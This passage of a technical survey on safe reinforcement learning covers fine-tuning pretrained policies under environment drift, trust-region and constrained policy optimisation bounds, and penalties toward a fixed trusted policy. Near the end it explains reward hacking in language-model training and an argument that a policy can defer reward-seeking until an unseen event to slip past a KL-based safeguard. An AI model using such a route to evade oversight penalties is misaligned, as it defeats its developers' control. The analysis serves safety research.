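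Li and colleagues tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 simulated tasks and their datasets with three pretraining methods, and ran each setting with 10 random seeds and 500,000 online steps. The outcome agreed with the prediction in 45 settings, partly disagreed in 15 (such as a tie where the theory predicted a winner), and was the opposite in 3. The predictions mostly held where the pretrained policy was better (24 of 32 settings) or the data were better (19 of 23), but not where the two were about equal (2 of 8). These counts depend on the margin for "about equal", which was 0.05 on a scale where an expert scores around 1. With a margin of 0.1, agreement falls to 37 of 63, though only 2 outcomes are then the opposite of the prediction.

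The averages below are for settings where the pretrained policy was better than its data, as a certified policy should be. Each row is a method that adds something to plain online training.

| Added to plain online training | Stability, 50,000 steps | Improvement, 50,000 steps | Stability, 500,000 steps | Improvement, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.35 | 0.17 | −0.40 | 0.43 |
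| Warm-up | −0.33 | 0.17 | −0.39 | 0.47 |
| Offline penalty | −0.16 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Old data | −0.29 | 0.16 | −0.38 | 0.42 |
| Old data and reset network | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Offline penalty and old data | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.27 |

Warm-up gives the largest improvement but hardly reduces the fall in performance. Keeping both the penalty and the old data reduces the fall by four fifths in the first 50,000 steps, but lowers the improvement by 0.04. By 500,000 steps, the improvement is 0.20 lower than with warm-up. Results vary widely across settings, so these averages show the general tradeoff but don't predict how a single system will perform.

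The table suggests keeping the pessimism penalty over a short deployment, or with a policy that is already close to the best possible, because it prevents most of the damage and gives up little improvement. Over a long deployment, the penalty limits improvement, and warm-up, the other way to stay close to the pretrained policy, ended with better performance in 27 of the 32 settings. A designer who can't tolerate a drop in performance would still keep the penalty and accept slower learning.

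To apply the rule, designers must know which regime they are in. That depends on the pretrained policy's real return, which takes trials in the environment to measure. When Li and colleagues sorted the settings by the critic's estimates instead, the rule's prediction held in only 51% of cases and was the opposite of the result in 30%.

The rule also compares the policy with past returns, so it assumes that the data still describe the environment. Li's and Zhou's teams both fine-tuned every policy in the environment that had produced its data, and Nakamoto and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work. The benchmark results so far therefore come from fine-tuning in unchanged environments.

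### Optimism after a change

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fine-tuning when the environment changes. Its experiments use a learned model of the environment that predicts an action's reward and how uncertain that prediction is. The researchers trained a range of policies on the same records, from optimistic ones that seek high predicted reward to pessimistic ones that stay where the model's uncertainty is low. They then fine-tuned each policy in the original simulated task and in a version with altered dynamics and rewards.

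The most pessimistic policy did best in the original task, but the most optimistic did best once the task was altered. The same reversal appeared in four other comparisons with different tasks and data. A plausible explanation is that a pessimistic policy returns to the states where it had plentiful old data, and the data on those states are misleading after the change. The right degree of pessimism therefore depends on whether the task will change, which the designers can't know when they train the policy.

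The HiP3 method postpones the choice of balance. It trains a pool of policies with different balances, narrows the pool to a few candidates before fine-tuning, and then picks one at every step according to the current state. It favours policies that have earned high rewards in similar states, with a bonus for those it has tried less. It updates only the policy that acts.

HiP3 and its rivals had 100,000 online steps in walking and running tasks. The altered versions changed gravity, friction, noise and the reward. Average scores over twelve datasets, where 100 is an expert in the original task, were:

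| Method | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| Model-based learning from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |

Some of the drop between the columns is due to the altered reward, which is lower for the same movement, so the columns are hard to compare. Within the altered column, the pretrained and calibrated policy ended on average 15 points behind a learner that had no offline training, though the datasets included recordings of random movement from which no method could learn much.

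In a harder test, with gravity raised to 13.5 (on Earth it is 9.8) and further changes to friction and reward, WSRL averaged 52.9 over six datasets, against 66.1 for HiP3. WSRL needs a good policy to start from. When trained first on recordings of partly trained behaviour, it scored 75.9 with the simulated two-legged walker, slightly ahead of HiP3. When trained first on random recordings of a one-legged hopper, it scored 9.5, against 65.4 for HiP3.

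In all these tests, the environment changed once, before fine-tuning began, and then stayed the same. The tests are more like the oil spill in the warehouse than the floor that keeps wearing. HiP3 also still suffers an initial drop in performance in its reported results.

### Choosing what to fine-tune on a limited budget

Comparing a pool of candidate policies leaves fewer trials for improving one. If episode scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and two policies differ by 5 points on average, the designers need 128 episodes with each policy for that difference to equal two standard errors. Five candidates take 640 episodes. At 1,000 steps an episode, that is more than six times HiP3's whole budget for fine-tuning, so real comparisons have to be much rougher.

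HiP3 normally ranks its candidate policies by running each one once in the new environment before the 100,000 fine-tuning steps begin. These runs don't count toward the 100,000 steps or serve as training data. The candidates can instead be ranked with fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from previously collected data alone. On four altered tasks, this lowered the final average score from 82.1 to 78.4.

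For a system that can do harm, one argument for ranking the policies offline is that running the whole pool in the changed environment includes running its most optimistic members, and no policy in the pool has a certificate. Offline ranking is also flawed, because it estimates how the policies would perform in the old environment. It seems to work here because it only has to keep a few good candidates, and HiP3 can still switch among them. The most-used candidate acted in only 42% of steps on average, and a version of HiP3 with a single policy scored lower than the full method in all twelve altered settings.

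### Faults in the machine and errors in the data

An environment can also change because the machine wears out. Suppose a robot's motors begin to deliver only 70% of the force the policy commands. For the robot to move as before, the policy must command about 1.43 times as much force (1/0.7). If an offline penalty keeps the policy's commands within 10% of the recorded ones, the policy can't make that correction, however much data it collects.

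Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) make this argument formally in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. If good performance under a fault requires actions further from the recorded ones than the penalty permits, the offline method generally can't learn them. They trained walking robots on expert recordings with a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. For fine-tuning, they dropped the penalty and, in some episodes, scaled the robot's commands up or down by as much as 30%, or 50% for the four-legged "ant". A search algorithm chose the scaling to harm the pretrained policy as much as possible, and the scaling stayed constant within an episode.

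The scores below are for robots facing newly generated harmful faults, where 100 is an expert without faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 13.7 | 12.1 | −21.0 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned without faults | 16.7 | 41.0 | 32.9 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned with random faults | 57.4 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| Offline, then fine-tuned with harmful faults | 83.5 | 55.3 | 91.6 |
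| From scratch with harmful faults | 57.0 | 27.6 | 24.0 |

A million more steps of fine-tuning without faults barely helped the hopper, so more data from an unchanged environment are poor preparation for a changed one. Fine-tuning with harmful faults made policies more robust but could lower their scores when there were no faults. The hopper's score fell from 111.1 after offline training to 84.3, although the ant's rose from 119.9 to 130.0.

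Ayabe and colleagues also tried keeping the penalty during fine-tuning, which slowed learning and gave slightly lower final scores. Replaying old data sped up learning for HalfCheetah and the ant, though the benefit levelled off once about a tenth of the old data was included. The hopper did better with little or no old data, probably because its clean records conflicted most with the faulty robot's experience.

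They then raised the share of faulty episodes when the robot's score improved and lowered it when the score declined. Their analysis shows how far the fault probability can rise without losing performance. If the expected return changes by at most L for each unit of change in the fault probability, and training at the current level has just raised the return by ΔJ, then increasing the probability by at most ΔJ/L keeps the return at least as high as it was before that training. With a gain of 2 points and L = 40, the probability can rise by up to 0.05.

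The designers of a training programme can follow this rule because they control the faults, but after deployment the environment determines the size of each step. By the same inequality, fine-tuning can keep up with drift when each round of learning gains at least as much as the next change takes away. None of the experiments here measures whether this condition holds.

In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study fine-tuning when noise or an attacker has corrupted the states, actions, rewards or dynamics that the learner sees. They find that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed, so it gives too much probability to extreme actions and wastes its exploration on them. Their method, RPEX, counters this by reweighting the exploring policy by inverse probabilities. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on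 standard datasets across many kinds of corruption.

Corruption and drift call for opposite responses. A robot should discount strange readings if a sensor is miscounting slips, but learn from them if someone has laid a new floor. The first readings look the same in both cases, so a learner designed to resist corrupted data could be slow to detect a real change.

### What a rising return can hide

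All of these studies score a policy by its return, and none counts violations of a safety cap. In the warehouse, a policy can earn a higher return while violating the cap more often.

Suppose the slip probability has risen to 0.2 and the robot is on the slow route, where expected collisions are 0.8, still within the cap. Fine-tuning begins, with deliveries as the reward. The robot tries the fast route and delivers more parcels, so the critic's estimate for that route rises until the policy switches. The learning curve climbs from the first day without any initial unlearning, but expected collisions have doubled to 1.6, well above the cap.

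Part of the problem is that these methods have only a reward critic. Its pessimism corrects for limited data, but also happens to keep the policy near behaviour that someone once accepted as safe. WSRL drops this pessimism for good performance reasons and loses both effects. A learner with a separate cost critic could relax its pessimism about reward while staying pessimistic about harm, using a cost penalty like that of Wendl and colleagues. Fine-tuning with a recovery policy that takes over in dangerous states also separates reward from safety.

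The certificate applies only to a particular policy. It covers the frozen phase of a warm start but no longer holds after the first update, even if the floor hasn't changed. For a robot with two routes, the designers can quickly recompute the worst case after each change. A neural network may change thousands of times in an afternoon of fine-tuning, and the designers could certify each version in advance only if they had a limit on how much one update can change the policy and how much harm a change of that size can add.

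## Limiting the size of each policy update

A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from the current one. Similar policies visit much the same states, as *Safe Policy Iteration* explains, so data from the current policy remain a fair guide to how a slightly different one will perform. Researchers have used this idea to bound how far performance can fall, or harm can rise, in a single update. At the step sizes people use in practice, most of these bounds are too loose to rule anything out. They also cover one update in one environment, whereas a certificate covers a set of environments.

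### Predicting a new policy from the current one's data

The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the return from following the current policy throughout. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on an identity now known as the performance difference lemma. For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

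J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a),

where J is the expected return. The average runs over the states that the new policy visits, with discount weights, and over the actions it takes there.

To prove the lemma, let V(s) be the value of state s under the current policy. Suppose the new policy takes an action in s, earns r and lands in s′. The quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s) is, on average, the advantage of that action. Adding these quantities over an episode, with their discount weights, cancels every V except the starting state's and leaves the new policy's return minus the current policy's return.

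The lemma also applies to costs. With a slip probability of 0.1, the warehouse robot's slow route costs 0.04 per step and the fast route costs 0.08, so the fast route has a cost advantage of 0.04 at every step, meaning it costs that much more. The discount weights add up to 10, so the lemma gives a difference of 0.4, which matches the gap between the total costs of 0.4 and 0.8.

The average should be taken over the states that the new policy would visit, but the designers only have data on the states that the current policy visits, so the usual remedy is to average over those instead. The result, called the surrogate, is exact for the robot as long as slips never change where it goes. Otherwise it can miss harm that occurs only when two changes to the policy combine.

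Suppose the robot can turn into a narrow aisle at a junction, and that speeding in this aisle always causes a collision. The current policy turns in on 1% of trips and speeds on 1% of its visits to the aisle. Ignoring the discount, its expected cost is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per trip. An update raises both probabilities to 6%, so the true cost becomes 0.0036. The surrogate adds the effect of each change separately, which gives 0.0001 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.0011. This underestimates the true cost by 0.0025, the product of the two changes (0.05 × 0.05). Halving both changes would cut the error to a quarter.

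The error in the predicted gain shrinks with the square of the update's size, while the gain itself shrinks in proportion to it. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration uses this difference. It finds a candidate policy with a positive surrogate gain G, then follows the candidate with probability α at each step and the current policy otherwise. The improvement is at least αG − cα², where c depends on the discount factor and the size of the advantages. This bound is largest at α = G/(2c), where it equals G²/(4c). Because G is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

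This argument needs accurate advantage estimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration still has no version that preserves its guarantee at each step when a neural network or another approximator estimates the values.

### The bound behind trust region policy optimization

Few practical systems flip a coin between two policies. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by Schulman and colleagues, extends the guarantee to any pair of policies. The method, TRPO, measures the distance between two policies in a state by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Moving the fast route from 20% to 25% is a distance of 0.05. Let α be the largest such distance in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action. Then

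J(π′) ≥ surrogate − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²,

where the surrogate here includes the current policy's return.

In the proof, both policies run side by side and choose the same action whenever possible. They then disagree with probability at most α at each step, so the chance that they have disagreed at least once before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. The surrogate has no error on episodes without a disagreement. After a disagreement, the expected advantage of the new policy's next action still lies between −2αε and 2αε, so it can differ by at most 4αε between the two runs. Multiplying this difference by the chance of an earlier disagreement and summing over all steps with the discount weights gives the penalty.

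If each update maximises the right-hand side, the return never falls. The right-hand side equals the current return when the policy stays the same, so its maximum is at least the current return, and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum.

Updates must be very small to come with a guaranteed improvement. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty is 4 × 0.99 × α² / 0.0001 = 39,600α². The surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 200α, because the expected advantage in any state is at most 2αε. The gain can exceed the penalty only if α is below 200/39,600, or about 0.005, which means that no state's action probabilities can move by more than about half a percentage point in total variation. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the advantages, because ε cancels. In general it is (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.056 for the warehouse robot with its discount of 0.9.

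Practical methods take much larger steps. They usually limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. Coursey and colleagues use a limit of 0.01 in the experiments described below. For a robot whose motor commands follow a normal distribution, this limit allows the mean command to shift by 0.14 standard deviations, a total variation of about 0.056, which is eleven times the threshold. The limit applies to the average divergence over states, so the policy may change more in some states.

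Schulman's team replaced the penalty with a limit on the divergence to allow large updates, and presented the practical method as an approximation to the guaranteed one. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later gave the approximation better support by proving a similar bound that uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), trust-region steps usually improve performance in simulation. However, this finding describes typical updates in unchanging simulators and doesn't guarantee that any single update will improve performance.

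All these bounds measure an update by how much it changes the policy's actions, and a small change to a network's weights can change those actions a lot. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of the large language model that runs an agent, a kind of compression that operators use to save money. The agent's performance on a simulated shopping site nearly collapsed. Compressing a policy after certifying it is also an update, and designers should measure its size.

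### Adding the safety cap

TRPO has only a reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds the safety cap. Each update looks for the policy that

- has the highest surrogate reward,
- has a predicted cost of at most d, where the prediction is the current policy's measured cost plus the surrogate change in cost, and
- stays within an average KL divergence δ of the current policy.

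If no policy in the trust region meets the cost cap, CPO updates the policy solely to reduce cost.

Suppose the robot's slip probability is 0.2 and it chooses the fast route with probability f at each step. Its expected cost is 0.8(1 + f), so the cap of 1 allows f up to 25%. At f = 20%, the cost is 0.96. Updating f to 25% gives a divergence of about 0.007, which is inside the trust region, so CPO makes the update and stops at the cap.

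Suppose the robot has only 200 steps of data, and by bad luck the estimated slip probability is 0.17. The predicted cost is then 0.68(1 + f), and the cap appears to allow f up to 47%. The trust region stops this update at about 26%, where the true cost is 1.007. If the estimate stayed at 0.17, later updates would continue to 47%, where the true cost is 1.18. The trust region doesn't prevent the mistake, but it slows it down, which gives time to correct it with new data.

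CPO's theory bounds the cost even when the surrogate is wrong. After any update that satisfies the three conditions, the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. For the robot, ε_C is at most 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 at a slip probability of 0.1, and with δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.51 above the cap. At a discount of 0.99 with ε_C = 1, the bound is 1,400 above the cap. If each step costs at most 1, the total can never exceed 100, so the bound is useless there, and it would still be useless if ε_C were 0.1.

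The bounds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, also loosen as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. Like CPO's, they leave out any error from estimating advantages and costs from samples. This omission is serious for a deployed system, because estimation error alone caused the failure in the 200-step example.

### Keeping the trust region inside the safe set

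Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the cap and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy estimates and to the cap having no effect on an update until the policy is close to it. Their method, C-TRPO, changes how distance is measured so that policies near the cap count as far away.

This method adds a barrier term to the KL divergence. With a logarithmic barrier, one of the two suggested forms, the extra distance is r − 1 − ln(r), where r is the fraction of the current margin below the cap that would remain after the update. Keeping the whole margin adds nothing, halving it adds 0.19, and using it all up makes the distance infinite. If the total distance is limited to 0.01 and the barrier weight is 1, one update can use up at most about 13.5% of the remaining margin. A robot with a margin of 0.2 could go down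 to about 0.173 after one update and 0.150 after two, but its margin would never reach zero.

If C-TRPO could solve each update exactly, starting from a safe policy, it would never violate the cap. But the exact distance depends on the new policy's cost, which is unknown until that policy has run. The practical algorithm therefore estimates the cost from the current policy's data and can leave the safe set. It then makes updates that only reduce cost. In the experiments, these updates continue until the cost falls to 80% of the cap, which keeps the policy from staying close to the cap.

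Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated navigation and running tasks, with 10 million steps and five random seeds each. C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the best methods, and its final policies met the cap, while CPO's did not. For a system that learns while deployed, total violations during training matter more than whether the final policy meets the cap. C-TRPO had fewer total violations than the other high-reward methods. A penalty method called P3O had even fewer but earned less reward.

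These results depend on having some margin below the cost cap. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the cap to zero, for cases where any violation is catastrophic. A policy that is still learning almost never has exactly zero cost, so CPO and C-TRPO often make updates that ignore reward, and their policies become cautious and nearly useless. On a task in which a simulated car must reach goals among hazards, C-TRPO completed 89% of episodes without a violation and CPO 82%, but both had negative average rewards.

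SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. If the largest possible reduction is 0.04 and the fraction is 0.75, the value Wagner and colleagues use throughout, an update must reduce the predicted cost by at least 0.03. They prove that, with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to its minimum and the reward to the best available at that minimum. With a fraction of 1, SB-TRPO is the same as CPO, and only the guarantee about cost still holds.

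On the car task, SB-TRPO earned a positive reward but completed only 66% of episodes without a violation. None of the methods was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues also assume that training takes place in a simulator or other controlled setting and do not address safe exploration, so their theorem covers the outcome of learning and does not rule out harm during training. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

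### Limits on importance ratios

Another way to limit an update is to bound the importance ratio, the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used relative of TRPO, does this loosely by removing the incentive to push a ratio outside a chosen range. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies a strict version, in which every ratio must stay between 2 − C and C. At C = 1.1, an update can change a probability of 20% to anything from 18% to 22%.

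The limit can also be applied to learners that train a model of the environment and use it to improve the policy. Such a model can be badly wrong about places the current policy rarely visits. In one example, a model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true rewards are all negative, because the current policy almost never goes there, and the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region. With limited ratios, the new policy can't visit such a region much more often than the old one did, so the model's average error on current data remains informative.

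The main theorem guarantees that the improvement in the real environment is at least the improvement in the model, minus an error term. The error term grows with the episode length, the model's average errors and a multiplier that depends on the ratios. At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier is 200 for an unchanged policy, about 300 if the largest ratio is 1.005 and over 1,000 if it is 1.009. With episodes of 100 steps, a ratio of 1.005 and an average reward error of only 0.001, the error term is about 30.

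The theorem also requires C to be below 1/γ, so when γ is 0.99 the ratios can be at most about 1.01. These ratios change the action probabilities by at most about 0.005 in total variation, the same limit as in the TRPO calculation. Both limits equal (1 − γ)/(2γ), although the theorems concern different errors.

Delgrange and colleagues ran their algorithm on 57 Atari games with the default settings of a public PPO implementation, and replaced the strict limit with PPO's looser one. PPO users commonly let ratios move by 10% or 20%, and if the defaults were in that range, the experiments took larger steps than the theorem covers. The algorithm still did better overall than plain PPO and than a similar method whose model training can push the policy out of the allowed range. This is good evidence for the design, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

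A small maze illustrates the model's benefit. Its two corridors end in cells where the same move is very good in one and disastrous in the other. PPO's network learned to represent the two cells as one state, so its best option was to avoid the move in both, for a return of about 4.8. The new method represented them separately and reached about 8. This difference would matter to an operator whose system must distinguish a common situation from a rare and dangerous one that looks similar.

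### Why small steps don't preserve a certificate

Even if one policy is certified, none of these bounds certifies the next, because a trust region compares the new policy only with the previous one, and only in the environment that produced the samples.

Suppose the designers certified the robot for slip probabilities up to 0.2, which limits the fast route to a quarter of its steps. The real floor has a slip probability of only 0.05, so even a robot that always takes the fast route has a cost of 0.4, and the cost cap never restricts an update. With perfect data and tiny steps, CPO and C-TRPO would both move the robot entirely to the fast route without any violations. But the certificate no longer holds once the fast share passes 25%, and the new policy would have a cost of 1.6 at a slip probability of 0.2.

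One remedy within the same framework is to apply each update's cap to the worst-case cost over the uncertainty set. The robot's fast share would then stop rising at 25% on any floor. With two routes, the worst case takes one line of arithmetic to compute, but for a neural network policy and a general uncertainty set it may be intractable, as Grand-Clément's result on evaluating policies implies.

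The distance also adds up over many updates. Suppose every ratio must stay between 0.99 and 1.01, so that no update moves the action probabilities by more than 0.005. A robot that takes the fast route 1% of the time can reach 50% in about 390 updates, and 99% in about 390 more. Training a neural network for that many updates can take just a few minutes. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact advantages, limited updates converge to the best possible policy from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. This convergence is good for learning, but it is possible only because the limits don't restrict the total distance.

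*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) points out that limiting an update relative to a policy other than the one that collected the data generally breaks the guarantee of improvement. The same problem arises when distance is measured from the certified policy instead of the current one, so penalties toward a fixed policy need their own theory, which the next section covers.

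Drift can also make the current policy unsafe. Suppose the robot takes the fast route 99% of the time, which is safe at a slip probability of 0.1, and the probability then jumps to 0.15. The robot's cost is now 1.19, and it must reduce the fast route's share to two thirds to meet the cap. With a KL limit of 0.01, this takes eight updates, even if the robot knows the new slip probability exactly, and it exceeds the cap until then. The limit that prevents large, harmful updates also delays this correction, whereas a robot with a certified slow route could switch to it at once.

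The time between updates also matters. Wagner and colleagues collect 20,000 steps for each update, four times as many as in the warm-up, which was already too long for a warehouse floor that keeps wearing. A real system with two routes could update far more often, but its estimates would be noisier.

### Robots that lose their legs

The April 2026 benchmark by Coursey and colleagues tests how such methods handle abrupt change. In one environment, a robot called HalfCheetah must run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. It loses a leg and later gets it back, with its body changing every million steps over eight phases. A four-legged "ant" faces the same kind of test with two legs removed at a time. In the third environment, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the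 cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The conditions favour the learners. They are given the timing of each change, and their constraints are soft, so a violation adds to the cost but doesn't end the episode. The researchers also tuned the safe methods on the undamaged robot, with five random seeds for each method.

CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, even though the rule about the mug had not changed and the arm had already learned to avoid the mug. They jumped again when the button task returned. Coursey's team concludes that CPO forgets its safe behaviour when the reward changes. CPO's design suggests a further reason. Its constraint uses costs measured under the current policy, so it can't respond to a new danger until the arm has tilted the mug and the algorithm has collected the data.

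To reduce forgetting, the researchers turned to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. After each task it stores the network's weights and estimates how important each one was. It then adds a penalty to the training loss on later tasks:

sum over weights i of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where θ_i is the current weight, θ*_i the stored one, F_i its importance and λ the strength of the penalty. The importance is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the policy's actions with respect to that weight, so it is high if a small change in the weight would change the policy's behaviour a lot. For HalfCheetah, λ is about 12.9. Moving a weight with an importance of 1 by 0.1 adds about 0.065 to the loss, while the same move for a weight with an importance of 0.01 adds a hundredth of that.

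TRPO uses the same derivatives to approximate the KL divergence, so EWC amounts to a soft trust region around each earlier task's final policy. This region stays fixed, whereas an ordinary trust region moves with the current policy. EWC doesn't account for safety, so Safe EWC, which Coursey's team proposes, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The results below are averages over tasks and seeds, and all the methods except CPO are variants of PPO.

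| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had a lower cost than CPO, a slightly higher reward, and less forgetting. The difference in cost is uncertain because the standard deviation was 452 for Safe EWC and 110 for CPO. The evidence is better for the ant, where the cost was 312 for Safe EWC and 886 for CPO, with standard deviations below 90 and almost equal rewards.

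The running tasks are also a lenient test of whether a robot remembers how to act safely, since one that has forgotten how to run can't exceed a speed limit. A method that replayed old experience had a HalfCheetah cost of only 667, but its reward was 505, about a third of CPO's.

On the arm, Safe EWC had a low cost but a success rate of 14%, against 85% for CPO, which spilled more coffee. A mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so Safe EWC's penalty takes 450 off the reward at every step. An arm that hardly moves avoids this penalty. Safe EWC also does not cap the cost, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the harm.

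EWC without the safety term had almost the same cost as PPO on HalfCheetah and a higher cost on the ant, where the policy that remembered how to run also kept running too fast. Another version gave less protection to weights from high-cost episodes so that the policy would forget unsafe habits, but it was about as unsafe as plain PPO.

In another test, they moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the HalfCheetah cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms. However, every figure reported for this version is identical to that of plain EWC, as if the penalty had no effect. This would happen if they added the recorded cost directly to the loss, because that cost doesn't depend on the weights and so can't affect their gradient.

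Safe EWC also needs to know when a task ends, because it stores the weights then. On a slowly wearing floor there is no such moment. It also stores whatever policy the robot has by then, without checking that it is safe. If designers start with a certified pessimistic policy, that policy is a better one to keep updates close to.

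## Penalising distance from a fixed trusted policy

A trust region moves with the policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Designers can prevent this by choosing one policy they trust and penalising distance from it throughout training. Developers of language models have often done this. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The reward model makes mistakes, so the policy can learn to write bad replies that get high scores, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty keeps the policy's replies close to the kind that people compared.

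If we treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − w × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where J(π) is the expected reward, π₀ is the trusted policy and w is the weight of the penalty. Here the KL divergence averages over the replies that π writes, and its unit is the nat.

For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies each reply's trusted probability by e^(reward/w) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose one reply has a trusted probability of 1% and scores one point more than each of the others. Its probability rises to 2.7% at w = 1 and to 99.6% at w = 0.1.

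### What the penalty bounds

If the trusted policy never takes an action, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite divergence, so the penalty rules that action out. The penalty for rare actions is much smaller because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. A policy that always chooses a behaviour the trusted policy shows 1% of the time has a divergence of ln(100) = 4.6 nats. For a behaviour the trusted policy shows once in a billion times, the divergence is 20.7 nats, and a policy limited to a divergence of 10 nats can still choose it about half the time.

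The penalty limits the total divergence only indirectly. Training starts at π₀, where the penalty is zero, so a policy improves the objective only if its gain in reward exceeds its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of such a policy is below 1/w, where w is the penalty weight, or 20 nats for w = 0.05.

The divergence over a trip also depends on how often the policy chooses a route. Suppose the warehouse robot's trusted policy picks a route at the start of each trip, and picks the fast one 1% of the time. A policy that always takes the fast route then diverges from it by 4.6 nats per trip, however long the trip is. If the trusted policy chose again at every step, the same change would add up to 46 nats over ten steps. On a floor with a slip probability of 0.2, the 4.6-nat change raises the expected collision cost from 0.81 to 1.6, well above the cap of 1.

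A tight enough limit on the distance from a certified policy can extend its certificate to new policies. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) applies constrained policy optimization's cost bound to the distance from a fixed expert policy. If the fixed policy is the certified one, the change in cost can't build up over many updates. The robot's total cost always lies between 0 and 10, so a standard inequality limits the change in its expected value to 10 × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over the whole trip. The trusted policy's expected cost is at most 0.404 for slip probabilities up to 0.1, so the cap holds across the uncertainty set if the divergence stays below 0.007 nats. That lets the share of fast trips rise from 1% to about 2.4%. At 2 nats, the bound is useless because it allows a change of 10, the full range of possible costs.

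### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Developers usually can't measure a policy's distance from the people they trust, so they measure its distance from a model that predicts what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution makes the penalty an unreliable safeguard.

Training the model on recorded behaviour makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy ‖ model) small, but together they put no limit on KL(policy ‖ people). Suppose trusted drivers never take the fast route, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people ‖ model) is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes a route that no trusted driver would. A policy that takes the fast route every time has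 a divergence of 4.6 nats from the model.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily close this gap. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with every possible program for predicting people's actions, gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n), and then reweights the programs by how well they fit the records. Their proof goes as follows:

1. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened. After E, it predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
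2. The records contain no case of E, so both programs fit them equally well, and the data can't lower the longer program's weight relative to the shorter one's.
3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator's prediction after E gives reward-seeking a share of at least 2^(−Δ).
4. A policy that waits for E and then seeks reward pays at most Δ × ln 2 nats, and it pays only once, however long it continues.

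With 20 extra bits of instructions, the penalty is at most 13.9 nats. The instructions are short if the reward and the event are simple to describe, but they must also include a number that depends on the agent's history, and the length of that number is harder to judge. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

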